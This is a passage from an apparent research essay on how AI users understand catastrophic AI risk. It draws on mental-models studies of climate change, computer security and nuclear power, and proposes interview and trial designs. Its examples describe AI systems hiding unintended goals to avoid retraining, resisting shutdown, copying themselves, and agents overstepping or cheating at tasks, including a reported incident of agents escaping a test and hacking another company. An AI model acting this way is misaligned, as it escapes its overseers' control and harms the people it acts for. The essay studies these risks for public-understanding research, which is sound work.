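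A belief can differ from an expert's without being a mistake. Lin says that "folk" describes a kind of explanation rather than the person who gives it, and that researchers and policymakers also use folk theories. Some critics of AI in universities call language models parrots or autocomplete, while other academics write of "proto-agents". Lin's own view, that these models simulate conversation and the performance of tasks, is one position in this debate.

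Field's survey showed that experts disagree about some steps in the argument about loss of control, so a fair test of public understanding would mark people wrong only on settled points.

| Belief | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Programmers wrote the rules a chatbot uses to write | Wrong |
| A chatbot finds each answer in a database | Wrong about the model, partly right about products that search the web |
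| Something that only predicts text can't carry out a series of steps towards a goal | Wrong, because agents already do this |
| An AI would need to hate people to harm them | Wrong, because a system can do harm while finishing its task |
| Language models understand what they write | Disputed, partly because people mean different things by "understand" |
| Sufficiently advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself | Disputed among Field's respondents |
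| People could always turn off an AI that misbehaved | Disputed among Field's respondents |

An interviewer can still ask people for their reasons on the disputed points. Someone who says AI will never resist being switched off because a database can't want anything has misunderstood what AI is. Someone who instead says developers will notice a dangerous goal in testing and train it away understands the argument but disagrees with one step.

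## Other everyday technologies whose hazards people did not know

Nanotechnology, carbon capture and geoengineering are weak precedents for AI because the people in those studies had no experience with the technology. A closer precedent would be a technology that people used or lived beside for years without knowing how it could do serious harm. Fossil fuels, home computers and nuclear power stations all partly fit that description, and researchers have interviewed people at length about each.

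The studies do not show whether experience gave these people usable knowledge of the hazard, false reassurance or neither, because none compared similar people with and without experience. For fossil fuels, that comparison would have been nearly impossible, since almost everyone in a rich country burned them. But the studies do show how much people can fail to learn about something they have known all their lives.

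### Burning fuel without knowing what it does

Around the end of 1989, 14 Americans, most of them from a township near Trenton, New Jersey, answered questions about the weather and the greenhouse effect for an anthropological study. Kempton's *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* (1990) reports that most had heard of the greenhouse effect but few connected it with energy or fuel. They explained it using things they already knew. Many thought it was part of the damage to the ozone layer. Others saw it as ordinary air pollution that filters and stricter controls could fix. Some had learned at school that trees produce oxygen, and feared that cutting down forests would leave people with nothing to breathe.

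Fourteen people are too few to show how common these ideas were. But Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, found much the same confusion in mental-models interviews. People blamed cars and factories for climate change, but also spray cans and pollution in general. They expected more skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone loss. Their remedies mostly involved cleaning up pollution, and few were linked to carbon dioxide.

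The team then turned what it had heard into a questionnaire. In the second part of the same study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) gave it to two groups chosen because they were easy to reach. The respondents were well educated, and presumably all of them had ridden in cars and lived in heated houses, but they had a poor grasp of the main cause of warming. According to Whitmarsh (2009), only 18% mentioned burning fossil fuels without being prompted.

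*Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) compared the 1992 Pittsburgh answers with those a similarly educated group gave to the same questionnaire in 2009. The new respondents rarely mentioned ozone depletion as a cause of climate change and were far more likely to mention energy use unprompted. They had also begun to distinguish actions that would limit climate change from those that are merely good for the environment. But many didn't fully appreciate that carbon dioxide is the main cause, or that burning fossil fuels is its largest source. Many also cited natural cycles.

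The confusion about ozone had faded less among other people. *Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson, 2011) describes 56 interviews from 2008 in the Pacific Northwest. Interviewees named ozone depletion as a cause almost as often as carbon dioxide. Pollution was the most common answer, at 60%, and when the interviewers asked what kind, some people meant burning coal and others meant litter. About half (51%) cited fossil fuels, but only 20% of interviewees cited both those fuels and carbon dioxide, the warming gas they release. Many named industrialisation in developing countries, but very few mentioned the electricity Americans use at home.

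The difference between the two studies may come from education or the method. In a long interview, people have time to bring up ideas they half remember, and a direct question can bring out even more. *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010) reports a national study by Yale researchers in which large majorities wrongly thought that the ozone hole and spray cans cause warming, and only 45% understood that carbon dioxide traps heat.

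Americans' knowledge of climate change improved in some ways between 1992 and 2009. They burned fuel every day throughout that period, so lack of practice can't explain why they knew so little at the start. The big change was in what they heard. Reynolds and colleagues describe a decade of explosive attention to climate change in politics and the media. The comparison is between two different groups of people, but it strongly suggests that people learned about the hazard by being told about it. Similarly, in the Dutch survey on carbon storage, many people didn't know that gas releases carbon dioxide, even though they lived in a gas-heated country.

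Experience of the weather sometimes misled people. Kempton's interviewees had lived through large temperature swings between summer and winter, so a rise of less than 10°F (5.5°C) in the average temperature did not seem harmful to them, even though the last ice age was only about 9°F colder than today. People were also confident about changes they had not observed. Kempton cites a 1977 survey around St. Louis, where growing-season rain, thunderstorms and hail had increased over the previous 25 years, but only 11% of respondents reported those changes. The most common answer was that there was less rain, perhaps because the last summer had been dry. People in an area where the weather had not changed gave similar answers.

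So using fossil fuels gave people almost no usable knowledge of the hazard, and their experience of temperature gave some of them false reassurance. Using the fuels may still have made the hazard easier to explain. People easily understood that warming was connected with energy use when Kempton's interviewers told them. Ranney and Clark later found that hardly any Americans knew how the greenhouse effect works, but that between 2 and 45 minutes of teaching gave people a lasting understanding. These findings give some support to the modest claim that AI users will be able to follow an expert's explanation. They don't show that driving a car helped, because nobody tested people who had no experience of cars.

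One of Kempton's interviews also shows how people can confuse a hazard they have just been told about with a more familiar one. A man the study calls John said at first that he had heard nothing about the greenhouse effect. The interviewers explained it, using the term about eight times. They mentioned ozone only once, to say that they would not be discussing it. Shortly afterwards they asked John about cars that didn't add to the greenhouse effect, and he replied that petrol had already been changed to "cut down the ozone effect". An AI user who hears about loss of control may similarly confuse it with hacking, or with chatbots making things up, because those are the AI problems they already know.

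### Worried for the wrong reason

People who confused climate change with other environmental problems tended to be more concerned about it. Fleming, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, analysed 77 interviews and two US surveys from 2016 and 2017. Nearly a third of the interviewees still mentioned ozone depletion. In the more nationally representative survey, of 1,820 people, the researchers scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (completely wrong). People who scored one point higher on questions about smog, toxic waste, spray cans and the ozone hole were about 10% more likely to be concerned about climate change, after adjustment for politics, other knowledge and several other factors.

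People who were one point further from the truth on the remaining knowledge questions were about 31% less likely to be concerned. Worry was therefore associated with both accurate knowledge and a particular kind of mistake, and a poll that measured only worry could not have distinguished the two groups. The results are correlations, so people already worried about the environment might have been more inclined to blame every environmental problem for warming.

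Mistakes like these can mislead people about remedies, even though they were also associated with support for climate policy. Dryden and colleagues (2018) cite a study in which a third of Americans thought that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would start to fall as soon as emissions stopped, and two-thirds said they did not know how long it stays there. Much of it stays for a very long time. Someone who thinks of carbon dioxide as smog may conclude that the world can wait until the problem gets serious and then clean it up, as cities did with dirty air.

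There is a plausible equivalent for AI. Users see companies fix embarrassing errors from one version to the next, and could easily assume that developers would fix a dangerous system in the same way. That assumption fails if the system has already copied itself or learned to hide what it is doing. A user could make this assumption and still tell pollsters that they were very concerned about AI.

### What people think hackers want

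Home computers are in some ways the best precedent for chatbots. Both involve software that people without training use every day, and attackers can turn both against strangers. Owners of home computers also have to decide how to protect them, usually without expert help.

Wash (2010) interviewed a few dozen US computer users for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* and identified eight informal models of the threat, four of viruses and four of hackers. Each model gave the people who held it reasons to take some precautions and skip others.

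| What people believed | What followed for precautions |
|---|---|
| Viruses are bad, with no further detail | A vague worry that offers little guidance on what to do |
| Viruses are faulty programs that you have to download and run | Be careful with downloads. Antivirus software is unnecessary |
| Viruses are mischief, meant to annoy people or destroy files | Avoid dubious websites and attachments, and keep protection running |
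| Viruses help criminals steal information | Scan the computer regularly, because an infection may show no symptoms |
| Hackers are young show-offs, like graffiti artists | Anyone could be a target, so some protection is worthwhile |
| Hackers are burglars looking for an easy way in | Make the computer hard to get into |
| Hackers go after rich or important people | Ordinary people needn't bother |
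| Hackers work for criminals and raid large databases | There is little worth protecting at home |

These beliefs have some basis in fact, since criminals do raid large databases and some hackers have been teenagers showing off. The beliefs can also affect which precautions seem worthwhile. Someone who expects a virus to wipe their hard disk has an obvious reason to keep backups, but someone who expects a thief to copy their bank details has much less reason to, because the files will still be there afterwards.

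Botnets are networks of hijacked computers that attackers use to attack others. Wash argues that botnets are hard to get rid of partly because they exploit gaps in how people picture computer threats. A person who thinks hackers only target the rich may be right that nobody cares about their savings, but the attacker wants their computer, and almost any computer will do. The owner may not notice, since a hijacked computer can still send emails and play films as well as before.

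Using computers therefore seems to have taught people useful things about some hazards and falsely reassured them about others. A user whose screen fills with pop-ups after visiting a dubious website gets a fairly clear lesson. But if someone's computer is attacking a bank without their noticing, they learn nothing from it and may conclude that the precautions they skipped were unnecessary. Inferring from a thousand pleasant conversations that AI is safe is the same mistake. However, the interviews can't show how common each picture of the hazards is, or how much of it came from people's own computers rather than from friends, films or the news.

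In *Too Much Knowledge?*, a later study, Wash and Rader surveyed a large, representative sample of US internet users. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to say they protected their computers. Having a definite picture of these threats, even a partly wrong one, may give people a reason to act. Or careful people may both read about security and install updates. Wash and Rader conclude that giving users more knowledge isn't simply better, because different kinds of knowledge lead to different behaviour.

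A false belief about computer security is good enough if it gets someone to install antivirus software. This is much less true of catastrophic AI risk, because ordinary people have no comparable protection to install. They can mainly judge what companies and governments propose, and to do that they need to know which step in the pathway to catastrophe a proposal would block.

### Living next to a nuclear power station

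Neighbours of a nuclear power station don't operate it, so they resemble people who live in a society full of AI as much as people who use AI. But they have lived near the technology for years and, unlike most drivers, have usually heard that it can go badly wrong.

Parkhill, Pidgeon and colleagues (2010), in *From the familiar to the extraordinary*, interviewed 61 people who lived close to two British nuclear power stations, Bradwell in Essex and Oldbury in South Gloucestershire. In these biographical interviews, people told the story of their lives in the area, and the station came up as part of it. Henwood, Pidgeon and colleagues (2010), in *Researching Risk*, discuss the value of this kind of storytelling for learning how people live with a risk. A questionnaire that opened by asking about the danger of radiation might have made the station seem more alarming than residents normally found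 it.

The residents had got used to the station, and on a normal day it was an ordinary part of their lives. But an event nearby or in the news could make them see it as a danger again. Parkhill and colleagues found that these events did not have to be nuclear or physically threaten anyone, since symbolic events could have the same effect. Residents' anxiety came and went over the course of their lives.

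The interviews were part of a larger project, which Pidgeon (2011) summarises. It covered three sites and included 82 interviews and a survey of 1,326 people. Support for nuclear power was generally higher in these communities than in national samples, and economic benefits, familiarity and trust in the local managers all mattered. This seems similar to the pattern among Canadians who use AI every day and worry less about it, though Pidgeon describes local views as complex, with anxieties below the surface. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear seen as 'part of the landscape'* warned companies hoping to build reactors that residents' support was conditional and easily eroded. *Living with nuclear power* (Venables, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2009) also questions the common assumption that people near an existing station will accept a new one because of the benefits it brings.

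Not every accident has this effect. According to a FutureLearn online course, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan hardly reduced support for nuclear power in the UK, because many people thought such an accident was unlikely there. An accident may therefore change people's views only if they think something similar could happen near them. AI companies around the world sell to the same users, which might make it harder to dismiss an accident as a foreign problem, though users could still say it happened to a different company's model.

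Living near a station reassured people, but the reassurance was unstable. It is harder to say whether it was false. A station that has run for decades without a serious accident may be well managed, and its neighbours could have good grounds for trusting the managers. The people who were most afraid may also have moved away or never moved in, and those who worked at the station had a reason to stay. The interviews were about how residents had come to see the station and did not test whether anyone could explain how a reactor might fail, so they provide no evidence that living there gave people usable knowledge of the hazard.

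This makes surveys of AI users hard to interpret. If calm and anxiety alternate in the same person, a poll that finds daily users relaxed may have been taken in a month with little alarming news. If users were anxious after a widely reported accident, that would not show that they had learned anything, because a news story can revive the feeling that something is dangerous without improving a person's understanding of how the danger works.

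### How far the comparisons go

The table sets the three cases beside catastrophic AI risk.

| | Can the user see the harm? | How long is the causal chain? | Do experts agree? | Where does the hazard come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fossil fuels** | Not while using them. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and people are poor judges of slow changes in the weather | Long: burning fuel, a build-up of gas, trapped heat, damage over decades | Yes, on the main cause | The product in use |
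| **Home computers** | Sometimes. Lost files are obvious, but a hijacked computer may work normally | Short for lost files, longer for an attack on a stranger | Largely, on how attacks work | The product in use |
| **Nuclear power stations** | Not before an accident | Fairly short: overheated fuel, a release of radiation, exposure | Largely on how accidents happen, less on how likely they are | The station people live beside |
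| **AI catastrophe** | Only small failures, such as flattery or an agent that oversteps | Long, with several steps that nobody has observed in full | No | Mostly more capable successors, though people could misuse current models |

AI falls within the range of the other cases on the first two points. Its users see more warning signs than drivers do and perhaps about as many as computer owners, and the steps from ordinary use to catastrophe form about as long a chain as they do for climate change. If those were the only differences, we could reasonably expect AI users to learn little by themselves and to put some of what experts told them in the wrong category, but still be able to learn the steps from a good explanation.

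Disagreement among experts makes that forecast less certain. In 1992, researchers could mark an interviewee wrong for blaming global warming on spray cans. They could also diagram what people needed to know and, seventeen years later, use the same questionnaire to see whether people knew it. Nobody could do that now for the claim that advanced AI would resist being switched off. A survey in 2043 might find that far more people believed the claim, but whether that was progress would depend on what researchers had discovered by then.

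Disagreement also affects how people learn. A great deal of publicity about climate change came with better public understanding, but also with the idea that natural cycles are to blame. Fleming and colleagues suggest that this idea was partly the result of campaigns that made scientists look more divided than they were. Weber and Stern describe how American public opinion on climate change became more polarised even as scientific agreement grew stronger. Experts on AI really are divided, so more publicity could leave people knowing that there is an argument, and perhaps which side they are on, without knowing what it is about.

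The last column matters even more, because in these cases the hazard came from the thing people already knew. Burning the petrol in a driver's tank warms the climate, a botnet runs on the computer on somebody's desk, and any radiation at Oldbury would have come from the reactor that residents could see. Once people learned how the hazard worked, they could apply that knowledge to the familiar object, and an expert could in principle have measured the exhaust, scanned the computer or inspected the reactor. Drivers could also expect next year's petrol to be much the same as this year's, whereas AI users and experts alike have to judge which features of today's chatbots will carry over to more capable systems.

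This arguably makes the precedents stronger. If decades of using a product taught people so little about its hazards, using today's AI should teach them even less about the hazards of a product that does not exist yet. But AI users can watch their product become much more capable within a few years, and the studies of drivers, computer owners and people living near nuclear sites can't show what people learn from that.

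The comparison is closer for misuse. If a model already in public use helps someone make a biological weapon, the hazard comes from the product people are using, and experts can test how much the model helps. Home computers are a fairly close precedent for this, because a hijacked computer also works normally for its owner while it harms strangers.

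## How to study and inform people who already use AI

Mental-models studies have used long interviews to learn what people believe about climate change and computer viruses. Nobody appears to have published one on AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent, *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021), is about predictive algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care. It drew on interviews with 11 researchers and advocates and with 25 members of the American public. The public interviews took place in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to its methods supplement (FrameWorks Institute, 2021).

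Other studies are less directly relevant. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how experts and the public rate AI, but ratings can't show how people think a harm would happen. Meier et al. (2026) interviewed 13 people to study why people deny AI's risks, and the main themes included jobs, privacy and resigned acceptance.

### Five changes to the interviews

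The standard method would need five changes for people who already use AI, starting with the expert model. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, so a diagram of all these risks would be unreadable. Researchers would have to choose a few pathways and draw experts' disagreements as branches. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed AI safety experts about how AI could cause an existential disaster. The most common answer was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but some disputed the assumptions behind it and others stressed instability and extreme inequality.

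*Why They Disagree* (2025) offers a way to find the branches by breaking speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of causes and counting how many speakers use each chain. In one chain, people rely on AI so much that they gradually forget how to maintain civilisation. Only one speaker made that argument, but users could see its first link, reliance on AI, in their own lives.

Researchers should then mark what use can and cannot reveal about each step. For loss of control, the notes might look like this:

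| Step | What use can show | What use can't show | Mistake it may encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces a goal the developers did not intend | Flattery, or an agent that cheats at a task | Whether a more capable system would have such a goal | "It's just a glitch" |
| The system behaves well in tests | Almost nothing | Whether the good behaviour would last | "Mine has always been polite" |
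| People give it access to money and computers | The permissions users grant their own agents | The access that companies and governments grant | "I decide what it can do" |
| It gains resources and avoids correction | An agent that oversteps to finish a task | Whether a system would do this for aims of its own | "I can just close the program" |
| Nobody can stop it | Nothing | Whether this could happen | "Someone would notice in time" |

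The last column is guesswork until researchers do the interviews. A similar table for biological weapons would have a nearly empty second column.

The second change is to ask open questions about danger before asking about use. When Gallup was designing its global survey, Lau and Nugroho found that an abstract definition of AI confused people, so the final version names common uses and specific tools. That makes sense for a poll in more than 140 countries, but in an interview about catastrophe it would steer participants toward those kinds of AI. An interviewer could begin with "What, if anything, could be dangerous about AI?" and keep asking how that would happen and what would have to happen first. The interviewer should bring up mass death or loss of control only when the participant has run out of ideas, and ask about the participant's own use only after that. The interviewer should also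 record unprompted ideas separately from prompted ones.

Third, interviewers need a detailed record of use, because people describe their use inconsistently. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 186 of the 815 participants said they had no experience with chatbots or language models. But 723 ticked chatbots in a list of systems they had used, so at least 94 people gave both answers. Perhaps some had only used a chatbot on a company's website. An interviewer could ask participants to open their apps and read out the product, the model and the number of conversations in the past week. For agents, the interviewer should also ask what files and accounts the agent can access and whether it has ever done something unexpected. The study should also include non-users, who may already know something about AI. One non-user in Gallup's interviews explained that AI tools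 improve as they get more training data.

The fourth change is to ask whether each belief came from news, fiction, other people or using AI. Beliefs that came from use need two codes, one for what people noticed in a chatbot's behaviour and one for what it told them about the hazard. When Kauk questioned 241 models, 88% of their answers at default settings named loss of control as the main cause of existential risk. Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous may therefore repeat the experts' most common explanation without having noticed anything in the chatbot's behaviour, much as they might after reading an article.

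People often can't say where an idea came from. One South African participant in Gallup's interviews called ChatGPT the 15th employee in his company, but also said "This thing is gonna kill us", because it knows our weaknesses. He might have got this idea from thinking about what he had told ChatGPT, or from a film. Asking when he first had the thought would help, and "don't know" should be an acceptable answer. Interviewers should also avoid mentioning films. In focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in summer 2026, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the script had already compared AI risk to science fiction.

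Finally, researchers should score understanding separately from worry. For each step in the table, a participant could get 0 points for leaving it out, 1 for mentioning it and 2 for explaining how it would work. On a disputed step, someone who can say what the dispute is about should get full marks whichever side they take. Researchers should also measure worry and hope on separate scales, since many of Gallup's participants felt both.

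### Coding one answer

The following answer comes from an imaginary bookkeeper called Dana, who uses ChatGPT every day and an AI agent about once a week. The interviewer has asked only what could be dangerous about AI and how it would happen.

> "It could get out of hand, I suppose. I don't mean *Terminator*. It goes after whatever it got marked on in training, and that's not always what you wanted. I told my agent to clear my unpaid invoices and it marked them all as paid. That's just a glitch, though, they'll fix it in the next update. My brother says the companies can't really tell what it's up to, and now they're letting it run everything. But somebody can always pull the plug. I don't lose sleep over it."

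| What Dana said | Step | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes after whatever it got marked on | Unintended goal | 2, because she explains how it happens | Unclear, so ask |
| The agent marked the invoices as paid | Unintended goal | No extra points, but a relevant example | Her own use of an agent |
| It's a glitch that an update will fix | Unintended goal | Recorded as a possible mistake | Perhaps use, from seeing earlier faults disappear |
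| Companies can't tell what it's up to | Good behaviour in tests | 1, because she doesn't say it might act differently when tested | Her brother |
| They're letting it run everything | Access | 1 | Unclear, perhaps her brother or the news |
| Somebody can always pull the plug | Nobody can stop it | 0 for now, because she gives no reason | Unclear, so ask |

Dana never mentions a system gaining resources or avoiding correction, so she scores 4 out of 10. Her low level of worry doesn't affect the score.

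Dana also contradicts herself. She says AI pursues whatever earned it marks, then calls an apparent example of this a glitch. The interviewer shouldn't correct her, but could ask what the update would change. If she says the developers would change what the agent gets marked on, she understands the problem better than "glitch" suggests. The agent may also have misread an ambiguous instruction, in which case the incident is weaker evidence about training than she thinks.

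Two people should code each transcript separately and then compare their scores. Ideally they wouldn't know how much the participant uses AI, so someone would first have to remove product names and remarks like the one about invoices.

### A trial lasting six months

Interviews like Dana's would show what users believe, but self-selection would still distort any comparison with non-users. The existing experiments avoided that problem, but the longest gave people only five evenings with a chatbot. A trial that could distinguish between the three positions would need to last months and measure participants' understanding.

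Researchers could recruit adults who use chatbots less than once a week but are willing to use them more, and randomly assign them to four groups:

- **No added use.** Participants carry on as before. Nobody forbids them to use AI, since a ban might make it seem threatening.
- **Chatbot.** Participants use a current model for a few everyday tasks each week.
- **Agent.** Participants use the same model, set up to act on files and accounts.
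- **Agent plus explanation.** Participants get the same agent and, in the first week, an explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

The researchers would score everyone's understanding at the start and after six months. They would then give the explanation to the first three groups and score everyone again a week later. The trial needs that last stage to test the modest claim that use makes an explanation easier to follow. To keep the amount of reading equal, the first three groups could read something else about AI in the first week. Field did something similar with experts, who read either a warning about technology or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

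| Result | If earlier findings still apply | If use misleads people | If use helps people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding after six months, without the explanation | The same in all three groups | Lower in the chatbot and agent groups | The same, or somewhat higher with an agent |
| Mistakes people make | Equally common in all three groups | Users more often infer safety from good behaviour or dismiss failures as glitches | Users more often connect a failure with the right step |
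| Gain from the explanation at the end | The same in all three groups | Smaller for users | Larger for users, especially with an agent |
| Understanding in the group that got the explanation first | Fades at the normal rate | Fades faster, as months of trouble-free use seem to contradict it | Lasts longer, because people find examples of their own |

Changes in worry wouldn't show which position is right. The study in the last row also needs a fifth group, which would get the explanation in the first week but no agent. Without this group, nobody could tell whether people had forgotten the explanation or stopped believing it because of their agent, so the group would be worth paying for.

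The biggest practical difficulty is that some people wouldn't stick to their assigned groups. Suppose 30% of the first group start using an agent anyway and 20% of the agent group stop using theirs. The two groups then differ by only 50 percentage points in agent use, so the measured effect of using an agent would be half its real size, and the researchers would need four times as many people to detect it. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250 people per group, so this trial would need about 1,000 per group. Interviewing that many people for an hour each would be very expensive. Instead, most could answer the open questions in writing, and perhaps 40 people in each group could have full interviews.

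News about AI would reach every group. A September poll described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) found that 69% of Americans had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and greater oversight. Random assignment prevents such news from affecting one group more than another at the start, though people with agents might pay more attention to it. Worry may also have little room to rise, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans already worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

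An agent might also work perfectly for six months, leaving its users with no failures to learn from. Researchers could include a few tasks in which they know the agent sometimes oversteps, using dummy files. They would have to report those results separately, because failures may be much rarer in ordinary use. Even a successful trial would reveal more about newcomers than about people who have used AI every day for years.

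### What happens when people hear about the risk

Researchers have already tested several ways of telling people about AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes one of them, the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. A moderated conversation of about 35 minutes followed, which included counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% of them didn't change their answer.

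| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. People who knew the arguments probably moved less because they had already heard most of what was presented. Higher starting estimates don't explain the difference, since the groups gave similar estimates before the event. The fall in experts' estimates comes from just two people. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates after about an hour on the subject, but nobody tested whether they could explain the argument any better.

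The event had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Soares co-wrote the study. The organisers asked about prior familiarity with the hazard only after the talk, which may have changed how people judged what they had known before. The survey didn't ask whether people used AI.

The experiment on human-like descriptions of AI ran from January to May 2026, with participants who had no background in computer science. For example, some read that researchers don't know how language models "think", while others read that researchers don't understand the mechanisms behind the models. With results for language models and recommendation systems combined, the wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including views on loss of control, and the result on the remaining measure was inconclusive.

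This bears on an argument about how to describe a real incident. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' activity on a message board as the creation of several AI "civilizations". Critics said this wording drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility, while the Fortune writer thought it made the incident easier for non-experts to understand. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that human-like wording shifts blame, at least after one reading, but it didn't test whether such wording helps people understand.

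Another 97 participants read the "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of that change may come from the difference between the questions. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because the question was the same both times.

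The researchers tested comprehension with questions such as what "goal drift" means (an AI's aims gradually moving away from their original purpose). Of the 100 people who started with the Doomsday packet, 97 got at least seven of nine questions right. But the questions were multiple choice, came straight after each article and served only to exclude careless readers. The scores show that people can remember the material for a few minutes, which is much easier than describing a pathway unaided.

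*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three University of Zurich studies with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The studies used only headlines and short summaries. Reading five items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. There was no consistent sign that people became less concerned about present harms.

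None of the three reports tests whether AI use changes how strongly people respond to the information. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't compare users with non-users. The language experiment recorded how often people used AI, and 41% did so frequently or very frequently, but its main analysis doesn't compare them with the rest. The data are public, so somebody could make that comparison. However, if the share was the same among people who read the Doomsday packet, only about 39 of them were frequent users, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

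### Starting from a failure the listener has seen

AI users can check some claims against their own experience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the message "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. Explanations that start from something users have seen avoid this problem.

Engagious also found that describing a real failure can make catastrophe more believable. In July, its script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script instead described the Hugging Face incident, which most participants hadn't heard of, and future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the firm had also changed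 other parts of the script. But AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also found that an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument it tested, which is some reason to prefer an example to a famous name.

People may mistake the example for the whole hazard. Someone who hears an explanation that begins with a chatbot inventing a court case may conclude that AI catastrophe means a chatbot inventing something with far worse consequences, and that a more accurate chatbot would prevent it. Conklin and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly blamed AI's harms on "glitches and inaccuracies", which they saw as exceptions, and also blamed ill-intentioned users. Conklin and colleagues advise communicators to avoid talking about "mistakes" at all. Their advice was about biased algorithms and they hadn't yet tested it, but it fits this problem well.

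Flattery is a better starting point than an invented fact because it can result from training that worked as designed. An explanation might go like this:

> Chatbots sometimes flatter people because people rated flattering answers higher during training. The training worked as designed, but it rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted. Companies use similar methods to train systems that work for hours with access to computers and money. If one of those systems learned the wrong goal, it might hide that goal, because developers would retrain a system that showed it. Experts disagree about how likely this is.

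The second sentence rules out a glitch, and the fourth and fifth move from the familiar product to the unfamiliar hazard. Researchers could test for shrinkage by asking, "If next year's chatbots never flattered anyone, would the danger be gone?" Someone who says yes because the fault would be fixed has shrunk the hazard to the example. Someone who says the danger would be smaller, because developers would have shown they could control what training produces, has understood the explanation. Researchers could also randomly assign users and non-users to read either this version or one that begins with training and never mentions chatbots. Users should gain more from the chatbot version if familiar failures help, and should more often name flattery itself as the danger if those failures get in the way.

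Biological weapons are harder to explain this way because everyday use offers no comparable failure, so communicators may have to use a story instead. In a study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. Communicators who used such a story would still have to explain which parts of the work AI could do and which obstacles would remain. Otherwise, listeners might remember the victim but not how the attack became possible.
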